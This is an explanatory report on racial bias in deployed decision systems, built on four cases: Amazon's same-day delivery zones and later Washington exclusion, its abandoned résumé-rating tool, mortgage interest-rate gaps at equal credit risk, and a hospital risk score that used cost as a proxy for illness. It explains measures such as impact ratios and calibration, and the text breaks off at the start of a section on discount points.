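# Racial Bias in Deployed Decision Systems: Hiring, Delivery Zones, Mortgages and Medical Costs

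## The four cases and the terms needed to judge them

Companies, lenders and hospitals in the United States use software to help shortlist job applicants, price loans and pick out patients for extra care. A *decision system* is software, or a rule applied to data, that makes or shapes decisions about many people. It can be a neural network or a short rule listing the ZIP codes a delivery van will visit. Such a system is racially biased if members of one racial group get worse decisions than members of another without a good enough reason. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a good enough reason.

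### The cases

In 2016 two Bloomberg journalists, David Ingold and Spencer Soper, mapped the areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery to Prime subscribers. According to Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016), they found the list of served ZIP codes in the source code of Amazon's web page and compared it with census figures on race. MIT Technology Review's *Amazon Prime or Amazon Redline?* (2016) relayed their finding that in several large cities Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in a served neighbourhood.

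The hiring case also concerns Amazon, where a team began building programs in 2014 that read résumés and gave candidates one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that the programs favoured men for technical jobs and that the company had abandoned the project.

For mortgages, the best-known evidence covers the prices of many lenders rather than a single program. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, compared the interest rates of borrowers who posed the same credit risk. Black and Latino borrowers paid more, and the researchers estimated the total difference at over $450 million a year.

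The fourth case comes from medicine. Many health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors, and buy software to find those patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients to whom it gave the same score.

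| Case | What the system decided | Who fared worse | In use? | Who documented it | From what data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery zones | Which ZIP codes got free same-day delivery | Residents of many mainly Black neighbourhoods | Yes | Ingold and Soper of Bloomberg; Knight Lab describes their method | Amazon's list of served ZIP codes; census data on race |
| Hiring tool | How many stars a candidate received | Women, in technical jobs | Disputed | Dastin | Interviews with five unnamed people who knew the project |
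| Mortgage prices | The interest rate on a home loan | Black and Latino borrowers | Yes, at many lenders | Bartlett and colleagues | Rates on two large classes of federally backed mortgage |
| Medical risk score | Which patients to consider for extra care | Black patients | Yes | Obermeyer and colleagues | Scores, insurance claims and health records of 49,618 patients at one academic hospital, 2013–2015 |

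The last column explains much of the difference in strength between the cases. Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, its scores and what later happened to the patients, so they could see both the gap and the mechanism behind it. Ingold and Soper had only the finished map, and Amazon declined to tell them where its Prime customers and warehouses were. Dastin had testimony but no scores that an outsider could recompute.

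Retellings often get both Amazon cases wrong. The recruiting tool is regularly cited as an example of racial bias, but Dastin's informants described bias against women, and his report contains no finding about race. It is also unclear how much the tool affected anyone's application. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. The informants said that recruiters looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them.

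Nobody has shown that race was among Amazon's criteria for its delivery zones or that a machine-learning model was involved, though the case is often presented as one of a biased algorithm. Amazon said that it drew the zones from the concentration of Prime members, the distance to its warehouses and the availability of delivery partners. GeekWire pointed out that Bloomberg acknowledged in its own story that there was no evidence of Amazon choosing areas by race. The gap on the map is still real, and a plain business rule can produce such a gap.

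### How a decision system is built

The medical software is a convenient example because all its parts can be examined. Its developers started with past insurance claims. From these they took the *inputs*, the facts about each person that the model may use: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. They left out race, which makes the system *race-blind*.

Next they needed a *target*, also called the label, which is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. They chose the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Training uses data from many past patients to find a formula that links one year's inputs to the next year's spending. For a new patient, the formula gives a *risk score*, a number used to rank people or set a cut-off.

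A score leads to a decision only when someone sets a cut-off and a rule for using it. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had two cut-offs. The system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment in the programme. It referred patients above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who received background information and considered whether the programme would help. The score therefore nearly determined enrolment for the first group, but only informed a doctor's judgement for the second.

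Spending mattered here mainly as a sign of illness, which makes it a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for another. Developers choose some proxies on purpose, as they did with spending, and include others without noticing. In a segregated city, ZIP code is a fairly good proxy for race, so a system that doesn't use race as an input can still sort people by race.

Any of these parts can create a gap between groups. In Amazon's recruiting models, the gap began with the past records, which were ten years of résumés that had come mostly from men. As far as anyone outside Amazon knows, the delivery zones used only inputs and a rule, with no target or score.

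### Measuring a gap

The simplest measurement is the *raw disparity*, the difference in outcomes between groups before any other factor enters the comparison. If 60 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants get an interview, the raw disparity is 20 percentage points. For yes-or-no decisions like this one, assessors usually work with two further quantities:

selection rate = people chosen from a group ÷ all candidates in that group

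impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-chosen group

Suppose an employer chooses 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.40, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) set a threshold for such ratios, known as the *four-fifths rule*, in its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, such as this employer's, as evidence of adverse impact. They generally do not treat a ratio above 0.8 as such evidence.

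The groups can differ in size. In an example from the EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guidance document on hiring software, 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm. 48 of the white applicants and 12 of the Black applicants advance, so the rates are 60 and 30 percent and their ratio is 0.5. Using the counts instead of the rates would give a ratio of 0.25 and make the gap look twice as large.

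The guidance calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", and the ratio can mislead when samples are very small or very large. If an employer picks 5 of 10 white candidates and 3 of 10 Black candidates, the ratio is 0.6, but one more Black hire would raise it to 0.8, so the figure is mostly noise. If a large firm picks 5,000 of 10,000 white candidates and 4,200 of 10,000 Black candidates, the ratio is 0.84, which clears the threshold, although chance would almost never produce a difference of 800 people. The 1978 text allows for both situations. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers.

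If 98 percent of one group and 96 percent of another pass a check, the impact ratio is 0.98 and looks harmless, but members of the second group fail twice as often. An assessor of a system that rejects few people should therefore look at the rejection rates too.

A raw disparity doesn't show whether the groups differed in something relevant. The *conditional disparity* is the difference that remains between people in each group who are alike in specified ways. Suppose Black borrowers pay an average of 4.30 percent on their mortgages and white borrowers pay 4.00 percent. The raw disparity is 30 *basis points*, the unit lenders use for hundredths of a percentage point. If the gap between Black and white borrowers with the same credit risk is 8 basis points, that is the conditional disparity.

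Conditioning can reveal a gap instead of shrinking it. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the patient-years in the hospital data and nearly 18 percent of the patients selected automatically by score, so the raw figures seem to favor them. Their disadvantage appears only when we compare how ill Black patients and other patients with the same score are.

That comparison is a test of *calibration*. A score is calibrated across groups when people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. Obermeyer and colleagues write the condition as

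E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

where Y is the outcome, R the risk score, W and B stand for white and Black patients, and E means the average. If patients with a score of 70 have three chronic illnesses on average, and this holds for Black and white patients alike, the score passes at that point. Everything depends on which outcome goes in for Y. The hospital's score was roughly calibrated for cost and badly calibrated for illness.

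All these measures require records of what a system did to real people, which outsiders seldom get. Outsiders can instead run an *audit study*, in which they send the system matched applications that differ only in a signal of race. In a typical audit study, researchers submit the same résumé under two names, one far more common among Black Americans, and count the replies to each.

### Two legal ideas

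US law separates two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of race, such as adding ten basis points to every Black borrower's mortgage rate. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. For example, an employer that hired only from certain ZIP codes, for work that anyone could do from anywhere, might exclude most Black applicants without ever considering race.

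In employment, the employer must justify the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even a practice that meets this standard can fail if there is a *less discriminatory alternative*, another practice that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap between groups. For example, if two tests predict job performance equally well, the one that turns away far fewer Black applicants is the less discriminatory alternative. Software makes such alternatives easier to find because, as the EEOC noted in 2023, developers may produce several comparably effective versions of a model before releasing one.

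The four-fifths rule now has weak official standing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines containing it adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment title of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the Guidelines, and the National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026. The ratio is still a quick way to describe a gap.

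### Why place still tracks race

In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency that refinanced mortgages during the Depression, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities by lending risk. Its maps marked the lowest grade in red, and most Black neighbourhoods received it. The Federal Housing Administration, founded in 1934, insured private mortgages, which opened home ownership to millions of families. But its underwriting rules treated Black residents as a threat to property values, and it largely refused to back loans in their neighbourhoods. Many private deeds also barred sale to Black buyers. The Supreme Court made those clauses unenforceable in 1948, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed racial discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes.

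*Redlining*, named after the maps, means refusing a service or offering a worse one in certain neighbourhoods, historically those where Black people lived. Economic historians disagree about how much damage the maps did by themselves, since many of the red areas were already poor and segregated when the surveyors arrived. The wider exclusion of Black families from home ownership is not in doubt, and its effects continued after laws ended it. For most American families who own a home, the house is a large part of their wealth. Families that lenders had shut out therefore had less to leave their children, who then had less money to buy a home in another district.

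Access to medical care also differs, even among people with insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues point to distance, transport, and competing demands from work and child care, which are greater obstacles for poor patients. They also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. A company that uses only addresses, or a hospital that uses only bills, therefore relies on data shaped partly by this history.

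### The order of the questions

An assessor can ask five questions about a decision system. The first is whether there is a racial gap, and how large it is. The second is whether the gap remains in a fair comparison. The assessor must choose what to hold equal and defend that choice, because in the hospital case the gap nearly disappears when patients with equal costs are compared, and reappears when equally ill patients are compared. The third is what causes the gap, which could be the past records, the target, an input that acts as a proxy for race, the cut-off, or the way people use the score. The fourth is whether the gap is unlawful, since a gap with a known cause can have a lawful justification. The fifth is whether the system's owner can repair it, so that the gap is smaller when measured again.

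## Mapping who is served: Amazon's same-day delivery

An outsider can measure the racial gap in a delivery service without the company's help. The job takes a list of the places the service reaches and a census table giving the race of the people who live there. From these the assessor works out each group's *coverage*, the share of its residents who live inside the served area:

coverage of a group = the group's residents in served areas ÷ all the group's residents in the city

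Take an invented city with two ZIP codes, only one of which gets fast delivery.

| | White residents | Black residents |
|---|---|---|
| Served ZIP code | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Unserved ZIP code | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Coverage | 80% | 25% |

Of the city's 10,000 white residents, 8,000 live in the served ZIP code, so white coverage is 80 percent. Black coverage is 2,000 out of 8,000, or 25 percent. The raw disparity is 55 percentage points. Treating coverage as a selection rate gives an impact ratio of 0.31.

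Dividing by the wrong total is an easy mistake. Black residents make up 20 percent of the people in the served ZIP code, but this reveals a gap only because they make up 44 percent of the invented city. If the city were 20 percent Black overall, both groups would have the same coverage.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

In a real city, the boundaries in the two sources rarely match. Companies define their service by ZIP code, while detailed census counts come by *block group*, a cluster of city blocks that usually holds between 600 and 3,000 people. Some block groups straddle a ZIP boundary, and analysts usually split these by area. If 40 percent of a block group's land lies in a served ZIP code, they count 40 percent of its residents as served. This assumes that people live evenly across the land, which is wrong wherever there is a park or a tower block, but the errors are small because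 block groups are small.

When the census units are large, splitting them by area can completely hide a difference in coverage between groups. Suppose the census published only citywide totals for the invented city, and the served ZIP code took up half the land. Splitting by area would place half of each group inside the zone, and the analyst would report 50 percent coverage for both groups.

Census counts at this scale are also survey estimates. Bloomberg's data, reproduced by Knight Lab, lists 687 Black residents in one Chicago block group with a margin of error of 389, so the true number could plausibly be 300 or 1,070. But errors in separate block groups partly cancel. If the errors are independent, a hundred block groups like that one would have a total of 68,700 and a margin of about 3,900, or less than 6 percent. A coverage figure for a whole city is therefore fairly reliable, though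 a claim about a few blocks may not be.

The choice of city limits can change the result a great deal. If the invented city also included an unserved suburb with 10,000 white residents and no Black residents, white coverage would drop from 80 to 40 percent and the impact ratio would double to 0.63. If that suburb had the service, white coverage would instead rise to 90 percent and the ratio would fall to 0.28. Service in the original two ZIP codes would be the same in both cases. An assessor should choose a boundary before seeing the results, and ideally report figures for both the city and its wider metropolitan area.

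Many residents aren't customers, so the result also depends on whether we count all residents or only members. Suppose that half of the residents of the served ZIP code pay for membership, whatever their race, but only 25 percent of white residents and 10 percent of Black residents do in the unserved one. Of 4,500 white members, 4,000 can get fast delivery, or 89 percent. Of 1,600 Black members, 1,000 can, or 63 percent. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.70 among members, compared with 0.31 among all residents.

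Both ratios are correct, but counting residents shows who could get the service by joining, while counting members shows who already pays and still can't get it. The lack of fast delivery is itself a reason not to join, so counting only members will tend to make the gap look smaller.

### Bloomberg's maps

Ingold and Soper's investigation grew out of a story about holiday shopping. According to Knight Lab, in November 2015 they wanted to know how many people Amazon's new same-day service could reach. Ingold, who had worked as a reporter in Chicago, noticed that the service skipped the city's South Side.

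After publishing the shopping story, the reporters compared the racial make-up of the areas inside and outside Amazon's same-day delivery zone. They took the racial make-up of each block group from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, using estimates that pool five years of answers. They used mapping software to compute how much of each block group overlapped with the ZIP codes on Amazon's list, and a statistics program to add up the residents inside and outside those ZIP codes. They also wrote a script that checked Amazon's list several times a day and sent an email when it changed.

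Bloomberg published the results in April 2016. By its count, GeekWire reported, 77.6 million Americans lived in ZIP codes with same-day delivery. The article concentrated on six cities. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in a covered area, which is an impact ratio of about 0.5. Ingold mentioned one of the underlying figures to Knight Lab: 96 percent of white people in Atlanta had access. If the ratio of one half held there, Black coverage in Atlanta was a little under 50 percent. The uncovered part of the city was its mainly Black south, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Amazon same-day delivery service racist?*

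In New York, Amazon offered same-day delivery in all of Manhattan, Staten Island and Brooklyn, but not in the Bronx or some mainly Black neighbourhoods in Queens. In Boston it left out only the three ZIP codes of Roxbury and served every ZIP code around them. Boston Magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury* described the neighbourhood as roughly 59 percent Black and 15 percent white.

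The map adds most to the percentages in Roxbury, because it shows that the three ZIP codes without same-day delivery are in the middle of Boston. A citywide ratio would be the same if they were at the city's edge, where several innocent explanations for a gap are much more plausible. An assessor therefore has more reason to ask about a gap in the middle.

### Testing Amazon's explanation

Amazon denied that a neighbourhood's make-up affected whether it got same-day delivery. "Demographics play no role in it. Zero," said Craig Berman, its vice-president for global communications, as quoted in Boston Magazine. The company said its decisions depended on membership, local demand, distance and carriers. The journalists could not test these reasons directly because Amazon had withheld the data, but the map allows a partial test.

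Distance alone can't explain why Roxbury was excluded. Amazon served ZIP codes on every side of the neighbourhood, so wherever its vans started, some had to go past or around Roxbury to reach customers farther away. Distance is a more plausible reason for excluding southern Atlanta or the Bronx, which lie at the edge of their cities.

Carrier supply is harder to rule out as an explanation. Same-day parcels could not go through the US Postal Service (Fortune, 2016), so Amazon relied on its own drivers and local couriers. Amazon told GeekWire that carriers had to be able to deliver until 9 p.m. every day, including Sundays. If a courier served the areas around Roxbury but declined to serve Roxbury itself, that would have produced the same gap in coverage. Amazon's rule could then have been neutral even though the courier's reasons were not, and residents would have had no way to tell whether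 the bias was Amazon's or the courier's.

Amazon's main explanation was that the ZIP codes it left out within cities typically had too few Prime members to justify sending vans. It said service would follow if more residents joined. Amazon did not publish member numbers, so nobody outside the company could check its explanation.

Even if the account was entirely accurate, a company that starts where its members are will start mostly in white neighbourhoods. Prime then cost $99 a year, and households with little money to spare are less likely to pay that. In a segregated city, these households are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods, many of them Black, for reasons that date back to redlining and earlier. Same-day delivery also makes membership more valuable in the neighbourhoods that get it, so more people there join.

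Suppose the company offers same-day delivery wherever at least 30 of every 100 households are members. An area with 35 gets the service, and an area with 25 does not. A year later, the first area has 45 because faster delivery attracted new members, while the second still has 25. The gap has grown from 10 to 20, so the new figures support the original decision even more strongly. Residents of the second area can qualify only if enough of them first pay full price for membership without same-day delivery. The rule uses neither race nor a learned model. Bloomberg's article similarly argued that a calculation based only on such numbers "can reinforce long-entrenched inequality in access to retail services".

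MIT Technology Review compared Amazon's case with that of Google Fiber, a broadband service that Google first built in neighbourhoods with enough demand. Critics said that this shut out poor areas. Google later announced plans to connect some housing projects.

The mechanism explains how a gap could arise without anyone considering race, but it isn't evidence that it did. To distinguish between the explanations, an assessor would need Amazon's data for each ZIP code: the number of members, the driving time from the warehouse, the couriers' offers and refusals, and the date of each decision. The assessor could then compare ZIP codes that were alike in these respects.

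Suppose ten mainly white and ten mainly Black ZIP codes each have between 3,000 and 4,000 members and lie within ten miles of a warehouse, and Amazon serves nine of the white ones. If it also serves nine of the Black ones, membership and distance explain the raw disparity. If it serves only five, another factor is involved. That factor could be race, but it could also be courier prices or fear of theft, and only the company's internal records would show which. The member counts must date from before the service began, because the service itself affects later counts.

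Amazon's response is also evidence. Less than a week after Bloomberg's report, it told GeekWire that it was working with its local carrier to bring same-day delivery to Roxbury within weeks. By early May it had made similar promises for the Bronx and Chicago's South Side. Amazon then said it would shortly cover every ZIP code in the 27 cities where it offered the service, and would not launch in any new region until it had a carrier for every ZIP code there. The Congressional Black Caucus passed that statement to Bloomberg, and The Verge reported it.

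Roxbury's Prime membership can't have grown much in a week, and its distance from the warehouse hadn't changed. Yet once the omission became embarrassing, Amazon believed it could quickly overcome whatever had kept the neighbourhood off the map. That is compatible with its explanation, since a company may follow a cost rule until bad publicity makes the rule expensive, but it suggests that the costs were never prohibitive. The pledge also replaced the rule that each ZIP code had to qualify separately with a commitment to serve either a whole city or none of it. The reports from that spring record Amazon's promises, and confirming that it kept them would require repeating the coverage calculation on the later list.

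### Washington's excluded ZIP codes

Six years later, in June 2022, Amazon stopped sending its own branded trucks to ZIP codes 20019 and 20020 in Washington, D.C., and left deliveries there to UPS and the Postal Service. Amazon internally called the change an "exclusion". The two ZIP codes are low-income, predominantly Black areas east of the Anacostia River. According to a court filing quoted by Smart Cities Dive, they make up two-thirds of the District east of the river, "historically the most underserved part of the District".

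The exclusion greatly slowed deliveries to the two ZIP codes, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, a December 2024 press release from the DC Office of the Attorney General. In 2021, more than 72 percent of Prime packages there arrived within two days of checkout. In 2023, only 25 percent did in 20019 and 24 percent in 20020, while the figure for the whole District rose to more than 74 percent.

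This is better evidence of an effect than the 2016 maps. Bloomberg's maps showed who was inside and outside the same-day delivery area at one point in time. This case has a dated decision, delivery times from before and after it, and the rest of the city for comparison. Deliveries elsewhere were getting faster, so a general slowdown can't explain the fall.

A shortage of customers can't explain the exclusion either. Hadero (2024), in *Lawsuit*, reported for the Associated Press that about 48,000 Prime members lived in the two ZIP codes, nearly half of the population, and that they had ordered more than 4.5 million packages in four years. The District argued that these members were more likely than others to depend on Amazon because they had fewer shops nearby. These figures don't establish how common membership was in the neighbourhoods that Amazon left out in 2016, but they do show that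 a poor and mainly Black area can have many Prime members.

Amazon gave a different reason this time. Its spokesperson Kelly Nantel said the company had made the change only to protect its drivers, citing "specific and targeted acts" against them in both ZIP codes. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon sued for excluding DC wards from Prime benefits* (2024) reports that, according to a source at the company, carjackers and armed robbers had attacked Amazon drivers there several times. It adds that Wards 7 and 8, which contain these ZIP codes, led the city in violent crime, and that carjackings in those wards had doubled in 2023.

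The danger to drivers may well have been real, but the doubling came after the decision and can't have prompted it. A proper test would compare attacks per delivery before June 2022 in these ZIP codes and in others where Amazon kept delivering with its own trucks. If those others included equally dangerous white neighbourhoods, safety would be a poor explanation. It would also matter whether a smaller change, such as delivering only in daylight, would have protected drivers just as well. UPS and postal workers kept delivering in the same streets.

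Attorney General Brian Schwalb's December 2024 lawsuit against Amazon concerned consumer protection, not safety or race. He sued under the District's Consumer Protection Procedures Act, which prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. The law firm Kelley Drye's *DC AG Sues Amazon for Failing to Deliver Prime Membership Benefits* likewise describes the complaint as being about residents who paid for benefits they did not receive. Schwalb's office accepted that a company may change its operations to protect its workers, but objected that Amazon had hidden the change while charging the full price, then $139 a year or $14.99 a month.

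The complaint alleged two kinds of deception. First, Amazon let residents of the two ZIP codes believe that they would get the advertised two-day shipping, which led some to keep their membership and others to join. Second, when members asked why their packages were slow, its representatives said that the delays were "never on purpose" or implied that they were isolated problems. Neither claim depended on the residents' race, so proving them required no comparison between racial groups. This helped the District because US discrimination statutes mostly do not cover retail delivery.

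Amazon called the allegation that its practices were discriminatory or deceptive "categorically false". It said that shoppers saw an estimated delivery date before they paid for an order, and that since 2022 it had delivered nearly 1.5 million Prime-eligible products in the two ZIP codes within two days. The estimate does inform shoppers about each order, but someone deciding whether to join Prime would not learn from it that Amazon had taken their whole ZIP code off its delivery network. The 1.5 million figure comes without a total, so it doesn't conflict with the Attorney General's percentages. With enough orders, many would arrive quickly even if three-quarters were slow.

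Hadero also cited a 2017 report by the local news site DCist that Amazon's restaurant delivery service, since closed, left out some Washington neighbourhoods, including one of these two ZIP codes. Counting the service mapped in 2016, three Amazon delivery services have reached parts of Washington unequally. This repetition is a good reason to measure coverage again whenever a company changes its delivery network. It is weaker evidence of a common motive, because the services had different costs and only the 2022 change came with a claim about attacks on drivers.

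Amazon ended the exclusion in April 2026, and on 1 October the Attorney General announced a settlement of $8.25 million. The Washington blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026), in *DC AG*, reprinted the announcement. Amazon will refund $7.25 million in membership fees, nearly half of what the affected residents paid during the exclusion, and pay the District $1 million in penalties. The refunds would come to about $150 each, a little more than one year's fee, if divided equally among the 48,000 members in the original complaint.

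Amazon decided to exclude two ZIP codes, and the settlement resolved a claim that it had misled its customers. Neither the exclusion nor the claim involved a biased model. If Amazon excludes parts of the District again, the settlement requires it to observe safeguards meant to let customers make an informed decision about their membership.

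## Comparing prices at equal credit risk: mortgage interest rates

Outsiders could not test Amazon's explanations properly, because only the company knew how many members each ZIP code had. For many American mortgages, the price of the risk that a borrower will default, which is the figure an assessor most needs, is public. Two large companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, take on that risk and publish what they charge for it.

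Without such a price, a gap in interest rates is weak evidence of racial bias. Lenders may charge more for a loan that is more likely to go unpaid, and they judge that risk largely from the borrower's credit score and down payment. Black families have less inherited wealth on average, so they tend to have less money to put down. A lender that set rates only by risk would therefore charge Black borrowers more on average.

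Timing can also create a gap. *Mortgage Prepayment, Race, and Monetary Policy*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that Black and Latino borrowers with loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac pay interest rates over 50 basis points higher than white borrowers do. Most of that difference arises after the loan begins, because white borrowers more often refinance or move when interest rates fall. An assessment of lenders' pricing should therefore compare new loans made at about the same time.

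### What the pricing grid holds equal

Congress set up Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy mortgages from lenders. A lender enters the applicant's credit score, income, debts and property value into one of the two companies' underwriting programs. If the program accepts the application and the lender makes the loan, the lender can sell it to that company. The company bundles the loan with similar ones, sells the bundle to investors and guarantees them against default, so the lender loses nothing if the borrower stops paying.

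In return, the buyer takes a guarantee fee. Since 2008 this fee has depended on a published grid of credit scores and *loan-to-value ratios*. The ratio is the size of the loan as a share of the property's value, so a $240,000 loan on a $300,000 house has a ratio of 80 percent. The grid has 72 cells, and lenders usually turn the fee for a cell into a slightly higher interest rate. The borrower's rate then has three parts:

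interest rate = market rate + guarantee fee for the grid cell + lender's own addition

Suppose two people each have a credit score of 730 and borrow 78 percent of a home's value in March 2014. One pays 4.50 percent interest and the other pays 4.60 percent. The market rate and the guarantee fee are the same for both, so the 10-basis-point difference must come from the lender's markup. It can't be payment for default risk, because the lender has passed on that risk in both cases.

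Bartlett and colleagues applied this reasoning to millions of loans with a regression:

rate = α × minority + grid-cell effect + month effect + remainder

"Minority" is 1 for a Black or Latino borrower and 0 for anyone else. The two effects account for the usual differences between cells and between months, so α is the average extra rate that Black and Latino borrowers pay when credit risk and timing are equal.

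The method depends on the lender keeping no credit risk, which is nearly true. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can return a loan to the lender if its paperwork is false or missing. They returned billions of dollars' worth after the 2008 crisis, but very few of the loans made since then. Some of the largest lenders also keep collecting the payments, which costs more when borrowers pay late. When the researchers left out the 25 largest lenders in each year, the gap barely changed.

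### The loans and the size of the gap

No single dataset contained each borrower's race, interest rate and credit score. Records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) included race, income, lender and census tract, but at that time did not include interest rates or credit scores. The researchers joined the HMDA records to three commercial databases covering property records, loan terms and borrowers' credit.

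The databases had no common identification number, so a matching program linked the property records to the loan terms by comparing 13 features, such as the loan's amount, its date and how it ended. The researchers kept only matches with an estimated error of 20 percent or less. They inferred a borrower's race from the name when it was missing. Errors in identifying race probably shrink the measured gap, because they mix the two groups, and the gap did rise slightly when the researchers used only borrowers whose race was on record.

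The final sample had 3.58 million 30-year fixed-rate loans from 2009 to 2015, with an average interest rate of 4.50 percent. Black and Latino borrowers took out 11 percent of them. The table gives the extra interest rate they paid on home-purchase loans, as reported in the working paper and in slides that Bartlett and colleagues presented in April 2019.

| What the comparison holds equal | Extra rate, in basis points |
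|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.0 |
| Grid cell and month | 7.9 |
| Grid cell, month and county | 7.0 |
| Grid cell, month, county and lender | 5.5 |
| Grid cell, month, and the same lender in the same county | 5.2 |

On a $300,000 loan, 7.9 basis points come to about $237 in interest in the first year. That is small for a household but large for a lender, whose average profit on a mortgage was about 50 basis points. For refinancing, holding credit risk equal widened the disparity slightly, from 3.0 to 3.6 basis points.

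The lower rows show that part of the purchase gap arises because Black and Latino borrowers more often use expensive lenders or live in expensive counties. The last row removes that part, which is appropriate for assessing how one lender treats its own customers but loses information for assessing the whole market.

The comparison in the last row can also miss discrimination. A lender could open a branch in a mainly Black county and charge everyone there high rates. The branch's few white customers would pay the same rates, so a comparison within the branch would find no gap. Bartlett and colleagues point to Sage Bank, which agreed to pay $1,175,000 in 2015. The Justice Department had alleged that the bank set higher target prices for loan officers who disproportionately served Black and Latino borrowers.

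### The 2019 and 2022 versions

The study exists in two versions, and people often quote the earlier one as if it were current.

| | 2019 working paper | 2022 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | Sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | Those, and loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) |
| Extra interest per year | $765 million | Over $450 million |
| Algorithmic lenders | Gaps about 40 percent smaller | Similar gaps on Fannie and Freddie loans; smaller gaps on FHA loans from 2009–2015 and FHA refinancings from 2018–2019 |

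The $765 million was a rough extrapolation that applied a gap measured on one kind of loan to every mortgage in the country. The researchers took all $9.5 trillion of outstanding US mortgage debt and assumed that Black and Latino borrowers owed 17.3 percent of it. They also assumed that a quarter of the debt came from purchases and the rest from refinancing, which makes the average gap about 4.7 basis points. Multiplying the total debt by the borrowers' share and the average gap gives roughly the published figure.

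The lower total in the 2022 abstract by Bartlett and colleagues covers loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and loans insured by the FHA. The abstract does not attribute the drop to any particular change. The journal version is the one to quote because it is more recent and uses a measured gap for FHA loans instead of an assumed one.

The comparison between algorithmic and face-to-face lenders changed even more. In the 2019 version, the gaps at "FinTech" lenders, which take applications online, were 5.3 basis points on purchases and 2.0 on refinancing. The sample included only about 42,000 of their purchase loans. When Bartlett and colleagues added other lenders with algorithmic systems, the number of purchase loans rose to about 355,000 and the purchase gap rose to 6.8 basis points, close to the market average. The claim that algorithms cut the gap by 40 percent therefore depended on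 which lenders counted as algorithmic, and the 2022 version does not repeat it for Fannie and Freddie loans.

A smaller gap at online lenders would not prove that software prices loans more fairly than people do, because borrowers who find a lender online may be more inclined to compare offers and could have got a better rate anywhere. The distinction between online and other lenders was also fading by 2019. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper, noted that 45 percent of the country's largest mortgage lenders offered online or app-based applications.

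### How race-blind pricing could produce a gap

*Cost Pass Through and Mortgage Credit*, a 2025 paper on guarantee fees, observes that lenders influence the cost of a mortgage in many ways besides charging for risk. They can charge more where they have few competitors, or to customers who are unlikely to look elsewhere. Economists call this *price discrimination*. The term does not refer to race, but Gillis (2024) argues in *"Price Discrimination" Discrimination* that the practice often harms racial minorities, because they end up paying more regardless of their credit risk.

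Suppose a lender's software adds 10 basis points to every loan in counties with little competition. If 60 percent of its Black borrowers and 20 percent of its white borrowers live in those counties, Black borrowers pay an average of 6 basis points more and white borrowers 2. The software never uses race, but it produces a gap of 4 basis points within every cell of the grid. A program could learn this rule from past sales, by finding which customers accept high offers, without anyone writing it.

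Shopping can have the same effect even when a lender starts with one price for everyone. Some lenders promise to match a competitor's lower offer, but only customers who have obtained one can use the promise, so those who approach a single lender pay more. If Black borrowers are less likely to get a second offer, they will pay more on average.

Borrowers with similar credit risk can pay quite different mortgage rates. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2020) compared FHA loans with the same down payment and no upfront charge for a lower rate. After adjusting for credit score, location and date, they found that the 90th percentile interest rate was 45 basis points above the 10th, a difference several times the racial gap.

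Two findings by Bartlett and colleagues fit the explanation. The gap is larger on purchases, where buyers may be in a hurry to bid on a house, than on refinancing, where borrowers have been through the process before and can wait. In the journal version, it is also larger in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. But the researchers did not know how many lenders each borrower approached, and they did not see any lender's pricing program. Loan officers can also charge more to people who don't shop around, so it is unclear from the gap whether a person or a program set the price.

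The explanation wouldn't settle whether the practice is lawful. US courts have mostly accepted only creditworthiness as a business reason for unequal loan terms.

### Discount points

The most serious objection to the 2019 study is that the interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price. Borrowers can lower their rate by paying for *discount points*, which each cost 1 percent of the loan. They can also accept a higher rate in return for a *lender credit*, which is money towards the upfront costs of the purchase.

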